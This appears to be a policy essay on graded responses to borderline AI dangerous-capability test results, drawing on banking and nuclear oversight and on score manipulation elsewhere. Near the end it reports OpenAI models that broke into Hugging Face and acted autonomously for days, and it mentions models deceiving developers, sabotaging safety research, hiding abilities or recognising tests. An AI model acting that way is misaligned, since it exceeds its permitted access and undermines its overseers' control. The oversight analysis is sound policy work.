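In a graded response, the developer's measures strengthen in steps as the evidence of danger grows, so a small difference in a result changes only part of the response. With a single cutoff, the same difference can trigger the whole response. Bank supervisors and the US nuclear regulator have used graded responses for more than 25 years. The banking steps are mostly small and depend on a simple count, while the nuclear steps are larger and depend on estimates of risk, which plant owners often contest.

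### Traffic lights for banks' risk models

Large banks can use their own models to estimate how much they might lose on their trades, and these estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. A model that underestimates losses would leave a bank with too little capital, so supervisors compare its predictions with what happened. Each day the model estimates a loss, called the value at risk, that the bank's actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Days when it does are called exceptions, and a sound model should produce two or three of them in 250 trading days, or about a year.

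The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, sorts the results into three zones and multiplies the bank's risk estimate by a larger number as exceptions increase. (The amber zone used to be called yellow.) The last three columns below, taken from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, give the chance that a model lands in each zone. A sound model covers 99% of days, and the two faulty ones cover 98% and 97%.

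| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Sound model | Faulty model, 98% | Faulty model, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The Committee rejected a single threshold because no cutoff on the number of exceptions would both reject few sound models and accept few faulty ones. A cutoff at five would reject 10.8% of sound models and still accept 43.9% of faulty models with 98% coverage. A cutoff at seven would reject only 1.4% of sound models but accept 76.4% of the same faulty models. In the amber zone, supervisors therefore raise the capital requirement and encourage the bank to provide more information about its model. In the red zone, they raise the requirement automatically or may ban the model.

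The size of each step roughly matches how wrong the model seems to be. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to scale up its estimate by the ratio of the 99th percentile to the 98th to get back to the 99% standard:

$$\frac{2.326}{2.054} \approx 1.13$$

The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone. Five exceptions raise it to 1.70, or 1.13 times the green multiplier, and ten raise it to 1.33 times the green multiplier. Within the amber zone, it rises from 1.70 to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92.

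The fifth exception takes a bank out of the green zone and adds 0.20 to the multiplier, while no later step adds more than 0.08. By the same calculation, a bank with four exceptions should hold about 8% more capital, but supervisors add nothing, because a sound model has four or more exceptions 24% of the time. The requirement still jumps at the fifth exception, but the bank only has to hold about 13% more capital and can keep using its model.

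Some details of the banking rules would suit AI evaluations. If a bank can't calculate a day's loss or its value at risk, the day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing from missing data. An AI developer could likewise count a crashed run as a success for the model unless testers repeat it. Banks must also explain every exception in writing, and can exclude one only under narrow conditions and if the supervisor doesn't object.

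Returning to a lower step is harder than staying on it. A separate test checks whether a trading desk's model tracks the desk's actual profits and losses. A desk that falls into the red zone loses permission to use the model. To regain permission, it must return to green, not just amber, and meet the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. This prevents a desk near the red line from losing and regaining permission with every small change in its results.

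The probabilities in the table assume that days are independent. But bad days tend to cluster in a financial crisis, as related questions do in an AI test, so a sound model may leave the green zone more often than the table shows.

### Coloured findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates each safety problem its inspectors find at a power plant by how much it adds to the risk of damage to the reactor's core. A green finding (very low safety significance) adds less than one chance in a million per year. White findings (low to moderate) add up to one in 100,000, yellow findings (substantial) up to one in 10,000, and red findings (high) more than that. In one white case, a piece of hose got stuck in the intake of an important pump. In a red one, a plant left flawed steam generator tubes in service, and one of them failed.

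The NRC then uses an "Action Matrix" to set a plant's level of oversight based on its findings. *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment* (Benner, Collins and colleagues, 2013) lists the planned hours of extra inspection. One white finding leads to 40 hours, two in the same area of safety can lead to 200, and repeated or multiple serious problems lead to 3,000. For comparison, a typical site gets about 2,000 hours of routine inspection a year.

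Plant owners fight hardest over the line between green and white findings. Benner and colleagues, six NRC staff who had not recently worked on the system, interviewed people inside and outside the agency, and both groups said that findings near a boundary often took a lot of time and resources to settle. NRC staff described cases where an owner spent far more on contesting a white finding than the inspection would have cost. Some disputes involved 20 to 40 people, and some owners built mock-ups costing millions of dollars. These are anecdotes, but the incentives make them plausible. A second white finding can increase inspection hours fivefold, so an owner has good reason to contest the first. Reputation is another reason, and one owner complained that a single white finding drew far more "heat" than 75 green ones.

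According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Significance Determination Process* (2002), the NRC aimed to settle a finding within 90 days of formally notifying the owner. Findings above green took 98 days on average, or 151 including the earlier assessment work. One official estimated that the NRC later lowered 30% to 40% of the findings it had first rated above green, partly because the early analysis was deliberately cautious. To one outside observer, though, the agency seemed to be "negotiating" with plant owners and losing.

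The problem persisted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) reports that staff spent about 13,000 hours rating findings in 2014, not counting managers' time. The NRC issued 17 findings above green in 2015. If it issued a similar number in 2014, that comes to more than 700 hours per finding, compared with a 40-hour inspection for a single white one. The true figure is lower because staff spent some of that time on findings that ended up green. The NRC didn't know how much time each stage took.

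More precise analysis would not have settled every dispute. People told Benner and colleagues that findings often fell in a "gray area" between colours, and that the panels that chose the colour sometimes treated an uncertain risk estimate as exact.

Still, a modest first step can reveal a serious problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes a plant whose owner, the Arizona Public Service Company, dismissed early warnings as isolated events and statistical anomalies. One reactor's results moved it up a level of oversight, and the extra inspections found more problems. The reactor kept moving up, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers. A speaker in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) similarly argued that the Pilgrim plant, which reached the fourth level of oversight, would never have reached the second under changes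 then being discussed to reduce the weight of white findings.

The nuclear system works less well when reducing oversight than when increasing it. Benner and colleagues found that the NRC could relax oversight once enough time had passed and it had completed its inspections, even if the plant's owner had not demonstrated lasting improvement. This could cause abrupt swings in the plant's rating.

It is also hard to tell whether fewer findings mean safer plants. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the average yearly number of findings above green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014. NRC staff attribute much of the decline to safer equipment, but some of it came from changes to security thresholds. The staff proposed changes that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by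 38%. Less inspection could itself reduce the number of findings, so a further decline would be harder to interpret.

### Zones and tiers for AI

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the traffic-light idea to AI. It places a "yellow line" at early signs of a concrete threat and a "red line" at an intolerable outcome. Developers can release green models routinely while continuing to monitor them. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red ones require a halt to development, release or both until the developer has reduced the risk.

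The lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and placed none in the red zone. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. This is the AI equivalent of a narrow result, and the scheme has no clear rule for responding to it. If a "possibly yellow" model gets the green response, the developer benefits from the uncertainty.

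The yellow zone is also very broad. A model that has just crossed the yellow line gets the same general instruction as one just short of the red line, whereas a bank's multiplier has five values within amber. The lab was mostly testing other organisations' models, so it could recommend a controlled release but not require one.

Developers' own tiers have similar gaps. OpenAI's framework has two main steps, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's has alert thresholds below its critical levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, with scores from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and they tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying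 them in advance. Outsiders can learn from such a tier that the company will do more, but not what it will do or when. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain.

### A ladder for a close result

A developer can work out its steps from the costs, as in the earlier rule for a single cutoff. Suppose that an unprotected release of a dangerous model does harm *H*, and that response *i* imposes a burden $c_i$ and prevents a share $r_i$ of the harm. If the model has probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected loss is $c_i + pH(1-r_i)$. Moving up to the next response is worthwhile when

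$$p > \frac{c_{i+1} - c_i}{H\,(r_{i+1} - r_i)}$$

The table below sets *H* at 100 and the burden of a delay at 10, to match the earlier example, in which a missed danger was nine times as bad as a false alarm. The other burdens and the shares of harm prevented are invented. The scores are for the 100-question test, starting from even odds.

| Response | Burden | Harm prevented | Best when the chance of danger is | Score |
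|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 0 | none | below 2% | 40 or less |
| Release with extra testing and monitoring | 0.5 | 25% | 2% to 5% | 41 or 42 |
| Access for vetted users only | 3 | 75% | 5% to 28% | 43 to 47 |
| Delay until stronger safeguards are ready | 10 | all | above 28% | 48 or more |

Scores of 49 and 51 now lead to the same response. The ladder helps most in the middle. At a 10% chance of danger, where the single cutoff was, releasing and delaying both have an expected loss of 10, while limited access has one of 5.5. (OpenAI used a version of that step when it restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools.)

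With the ladder, the developer delays 31% of safe models, compared with 54% under a single cutoff at 45, and gives an ordinary release to 0.2% of dangerous models instead of 1.8%. However, about 6% of dangerous models would get limited access, which in this example prevents only three-quarters of the harm. Across all models, the expected loss falls by just 7%, because most of them score well away from the cutoff.

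A model's step should change when the evidence changes. A model that scored in the retest band given earlier (41 to 50) would stay on its current step until testers had asked the 100 extra questions. Over all 200 questions, limited access would start at a total score of 93 and a delay at 98. A model that scored 44 and then 54 would total 98 and move up from limited access to a delay, while one that scored 49 and then 43 would total 92 and move down from a delay to extra monitoring.

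Evidence of weak elicitation should also move a model up. If testers learn that their setup lowered every model's success rate by five points, the chance of danger after a score of 43 rises from 6% to 31%, which calls for a delay. Other reasons to move up include a score that was still rising when the test reached its computing limit, signs that the model recognised the test, and real misuse found through monitoring. A model could move down if an independent team with more time and better tools found no additional ability.

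Tests of the safeguards can change which steps the developer should use. If attackers got past the access controls so often that limited access prevented only 40% of the harm, limited access would never be the best response. The developer should then go straight from monitoring to a delay at about a 13% chance of danger, which corresponds to a score of 46.

A model should not move down a step just because time has passed, as a nuclear plant could. The developer should also copy the banks' rule for trading desks and require a result clearly below a boundary before it relaxes any measure. Some measures, such as stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, take months to build, so work on them has to start at a lower step than the one that requires them.

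### More boundaries, and steps that do too little

Critics can fairly object that a ladder replaces one arbitrary cutoff with three. In the example, about 9% of models score right next to the single cutoff, compared with 23% for the ladder's boundaries. If staff argued over each of these cases as nuclear plant owners do, the ladder's drawbacks could outweigh its benefits.

Small steps and simple triggers give people less reason to dispute a narrow result. A bank that goes from five exceptions to six holds about 4% more capital, which is hardly worth a long dispute. A plant owner facing its second white finding has much more to lose. A response ladder for AI should not have a jump like the plant owner's, especially at the first boundary, where most disputes are likely to start. If the first step requires only extra testing and monitoring, a developer can often complete it in less time than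 it would spend arguing about the score.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* describes one way to set such a boundary without knowing exactly where danger begins. For performance measures such as unplanned shutdowns, the NRC drew the line between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had outperformed. It based most of the higher lines on risk. An AI developer could similarly start extra testing whenever a model's result was unusual compared with those of earlier models, and take more burdensome steps only when there was evidence of danger. But models improve quickly, so the developer would have to keep using the same comparison group, or a dangerous level of ability could come to count as normal.

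A more serious worry is that a small step can be an excuse for avoiding a larger one. A company could add some monitoring, announce that it had responded, and put off stronger measures indefinitely. The formula can partly guard against this. If monitoring prevented only 5% of the harm at the same burden of 0.5, it would never be the best response, because limited access would already be better than an ordinary release at a 4% chance of danger. A developer that wants to include a weak step should have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify its burden.

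Each step also needs a deadline. If testers haven't finished the extra tests by then, the response should move up a step, so that nobody gains by leaving the question open. Several close results should also count together. A model with a 23% chance of being dangerous in each of two unrelated areas has a 41% chance of being dangerous in at least one. Each result alone would justify limited access, but if one delay would deal with both dangers, the developer should delay. Some plant owners objected to the NRC's practice of treating two white findings like a yellow one. Their objection has some merit when the combined response is far stronger than the combined risk justifies, but ignoring how the risks add up would be worse.

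### Publishing the weights

A stepped response works only if the developer can tighten it later, which it can't do once anyone can download the model's weights. The middle steps then prevent almost nothing, so the developer can only choose whether to publish the weights. Of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested, 13 already had public weights, so for those a yellow rating came too late for a controlled release.

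However, a developer can still take steps before it publishes. Suppose that a model scores 44, which leaves an 8% chance of danger. Publishing has an expected harm of 8 and withholding the weights permanently has a burden of 10, so publishing looks slightly better. If another month of testing had a burden of 1 and settled the question, the developer would withhold the weights only if the model proved dangerous, and its expected loss would be

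$$1 + 0.08 \times 10 = 1.8$$

Waiting is therefore much better than either choice. Real tests rarely settle the question fully, so waiting would help less in practice. The harm from published weights could also be greater than in the example.

While it waits to publish the weights, the developer could offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. This would not show what an attacker could do by training the model further, so testers would have to try that themselves before the developer published the weights.

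## Who should decide a close case, and what keeps the rule from being bent?

A developer shouldn't have the final say on whether its own close result counts as a pass. When the people producing a score want it to clear a cutoff, results that should fall just short often end up just past it. In schools and factories, this happened much less once someone independent took the measurements. AI companies still set their own thresholds and interpret their own results, and the laws in force in December 2026 mostly leave those choices to them.

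### Scores that cluster on the passing side

High-school students in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100, with passing cutoffs at 55 and 65. For years, teachers at the student's own school graded them. In maths and science, the rules required any exam that scored from 60 to 64, just below the higher cutoff, to be graded again.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that from 2004 to 2010, New York City teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. Students could hardly have aimed for a cutoff score such as 65 themselves, because only graders had the chart that converted raw points into final scores. In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading near misses, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took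 over the grading.

School ratings and performance pay didn't explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to help their students. AI staff who believe a model is harmless could also nudge its score in good faith. Inflating a student's score made the student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about ten points less likely to take advanced courses, apparently because some students moved on before they had mastered the basics.

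Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was no higher than 100. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found suspicious readings at this cutoff in about half the cities it studied between 2001 and 2010. According to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, Chengdu reported 52 days just under the cutoff in 2007 and none just over it. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year resulted from manipulation.

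The central government later had monitoring stations send their readings to it automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of small airborne particles (PM10) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level after the change. Satellite data showed no jump, so the air itself had probably not changed, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment as before.

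A jump that large suggests that some cities had lowered their readings in general, not only on days close to the cutoff. An AI developer could do the same by making little effort to elicit its model's capabilities, which would lower all of its scores without creating a cluster at the cutoff. The absence of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that a developer has not manipulated its scores.

The evidence from drug trials is more encouraging. A trial usually counts as a success if its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing, is below 5%. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, studied about 7,600 main results from a public US registry. They found no spike in results that narrowly passed, although earlier research had found such spikes in academic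 journals. Large final-stage trials run by smaller companies did show a jump at the threshold, which suggests that some of these companies left out unsuccessful results. Registration may have deterred most companies from manipulating their results, but part of the difference could arise because journals prefer to publish successes.

A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI evaluations. Suppose honest close results would split evenly between passes and failures, but developers turned 40% of the failures into passes, as New York's teachers did. Passes would then make up 70% of close results. With about 37 close results, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the usual 5% significance level. Individual developers publish far fewer, so the regulator would have to collect results from all of them.

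### How a developer could bend a close result

A developer can bend the rule by changing the test. xAI changed its honesty test after Grok 4.1 narrowly passed it. The reason seems sound, but xAI didn't publish a new score for that model.

A developer could also run a test several times and report only the best result. No public case shows a company hiding a failed run, but outsiders could rarely tell if one had. METR could criticise Anthropic's selective follow-up to a staff survey only because Anthropic had disclosed the follow-up.

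Redefining a threshold or the safeguards attached to it is easier to spot. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped an early promise about defining Level 4 by the time it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy included capability thresholds for Level 4, and the company had tested the model against them. The web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the dropped promise, though it linked to a document that discussed it. Critics also objected that Anthropic had relaxed a security requirement shortly before the release. Some suspected that the company had not met the old requirement, but they could not check.

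Finally, a company can weaken its whole framework. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that several firm commitments had become optional or vague.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers would try to defeat the safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | The company would notify law enforcement "immediately" | The company "may notify" law enforcement |
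| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | New tests and threat models "will" lead to an updated safety case | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Monitoring after release draws on a list of sources, such as misuse incidents | Monitoring after release, with no list |

Neither company clearly explained these changes. Both may still follow the stricter practices internally, and there is no evidence that either made the changes to get a particular model past a close result. But when a company gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026, so companies can explain such changes.

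### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers its AI Office has had to address violations since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information and access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines, which WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with technical discussions with the company, so it may settle many disagreements about close results in private.

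Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's text, they must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. Whenever they revise their framework, they must explain how and why, and they must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A signatory would now have to give reasons for changes like those in the table.

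California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

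Neither the EU rules nor California's law specifies what a developer should do when a score is too close to a cutoff to be conclusive. The EU Code's safety margin comes nearest to doing so, but each company decides how wide to make it. The Code also requires companies to review their risk assessments after a "near miss", which it defines as a serious incident that almost happened, so a test score that almost crossed a threshold doesn't count.

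### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about a borderline judgement. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a High model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them.

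OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

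Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was weak. The company based its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks", though with a user who can steer it as it works.

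At least on the public evidence, OpenAI had therefore not ruled out long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as if it had ruled it out. It did the opposite with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out Critical capability. The framework's wording allowed both approaches, and OpenAI interpreted that wording itself.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said this clearly showed long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability five months earlier.

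The incident also led to a new argument about wording. Several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would have required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed that a plain reading suggested this, but noted that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

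When the Midas Project made its complaint in February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court hearing such a case would have to interpret OpenAI's own framework. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because violations of a vague promise are harder to prove.

### Rules and records made before the test

Setting the rules in advance would prevent some of these disputes, but only if the rules are detailed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 statistical results from randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result crosses the threshold for significance. Studies that were only registered beforehand showed no less sign of p-hacking than unregistered ones,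 but those that also had a detailed analysis plan did show less.

A promise to "evaluate cybersecurity before release" is like registering a study without a plan. A useful plan would specify the number of runs, how to elicit the model's capabilities, how to treat crashed runs, and which scores call for a retest. It would also define any term that could decide the outcome. If OpenAI had specified in advance how it would test for long-range autonomy and what result would rule it out, outsiders could have checked its conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex.

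The developer could deposit the plan with a regulator or another outside body before testing starts, and register each run before the result is known. If it later left out a run, the gap would be visible. Somebody would still have to look for such gaps, since some smaller companies seem to have left out unsuccessful results despite the drug registry.

The EU Code provides a partial safeguard. A signatory must give the AI Office all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also explain how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the company decides which results are relevant, so it could leave out a bad run that it blamed on a faulty server. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

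### Reviewers the developer does not choose

In most of the companies Stelling and colleagues studied, the chief executive has wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model, and the board provides little challenge. OpenAI is formally an exception, because its board can reverse a decision. It also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but company leaders can act without it. The EU Code asks companies to put risk monitoring under an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. This should reduce the pressure on close decisions, though that executive still works for a company that wants to release the model.

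Hiring an outside reviewer doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and some audit fees were too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half of the plants, assigned their auditors at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the readings, with a 20% chance of a visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

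Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say which one mattered most.

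AI evaluation is closer to Gujarat's old system. None of the 12 companies studied by Stelling and colleagues promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Under the EU Code, a company still chooses its own evaluator, though it must explain the choice to the AI Office.

The Code normally lets a company block the findings of independent post-release evaluators for at most 30 business days, or six weeks. That is longer than the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. If a company withheld a reviewer's objections to a close result for that long before a launch, the public would learn of them too late. For close results, a regulator could instead assign a reviewer from an approved list, pay the reviewer from a fund supported by all developers, and require the verdict to be published before release.

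### Tests run by the regulator

A regulator can also repeat the tests itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code. It doesn't have to retest every model, because the chance of a retest may be enough to discourage false results.

If a company gains *G* from a false pass and pays a fine *F* when caught, cheating loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught, *q*, is high enough:

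$$q > \frac{G}{F}$$

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion, and delaying a model by a month would cost it 10% of that month's revenue, or about $83 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million, so the company would have to face at least a 28% chance of getting caught for the fine to deter cheating. A 20% chance of a recheck, as in Gujarat, would not be enough. At California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, cheating would be profitable even if detection were certain. The revenue and the cost of delay are invented, and the calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, the EU's power to withdraw a model, and the honesty of the staff, all of which would make cheating less attractive.

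### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Developers can reasonably object that outside review takes time, and that a delay of several weeks is expensive when competitors release new models every few months. A regulator could limit the delay by reviewing only results inside a retest band fixed in advance, and by assigning the reviewer before testing starts. To save time, the EU Code already lets a company put a model on the market with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. That would be a mistake for a close result, because the regulator would see the full evidence only after the release.

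The need for secrecy is a stronger objection when a test covers weapons, because publishing the questions and answers could help an attacker. It would also let future models learn the answers during training. But a developer can publish the number of runs, the scores, the computing limits and the reasons for discarding a run without revealing the questions. The regulator can receive the rest in confidence, as the AI Office does under the Code.

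Developers can also argue that outsiders know less about their models and may miss abilities that company staff would find. This is a good reason to distrust a low score from an outside team, but not a high one. A reviewer's result should therefore be able to turn a narrow pass into a failure, but should reverse a narrow failure only if the reviewer had at least as much time, computing power and access as the developer.

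Regulators also need enough skilled staff. When the Code came out in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office. They warned that the unit's staff were excellent but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They pointed to the UK's AISI, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries. Governments can therefore get the expertise, though a reviewer who used to work for a developer should not judge that company's close results.
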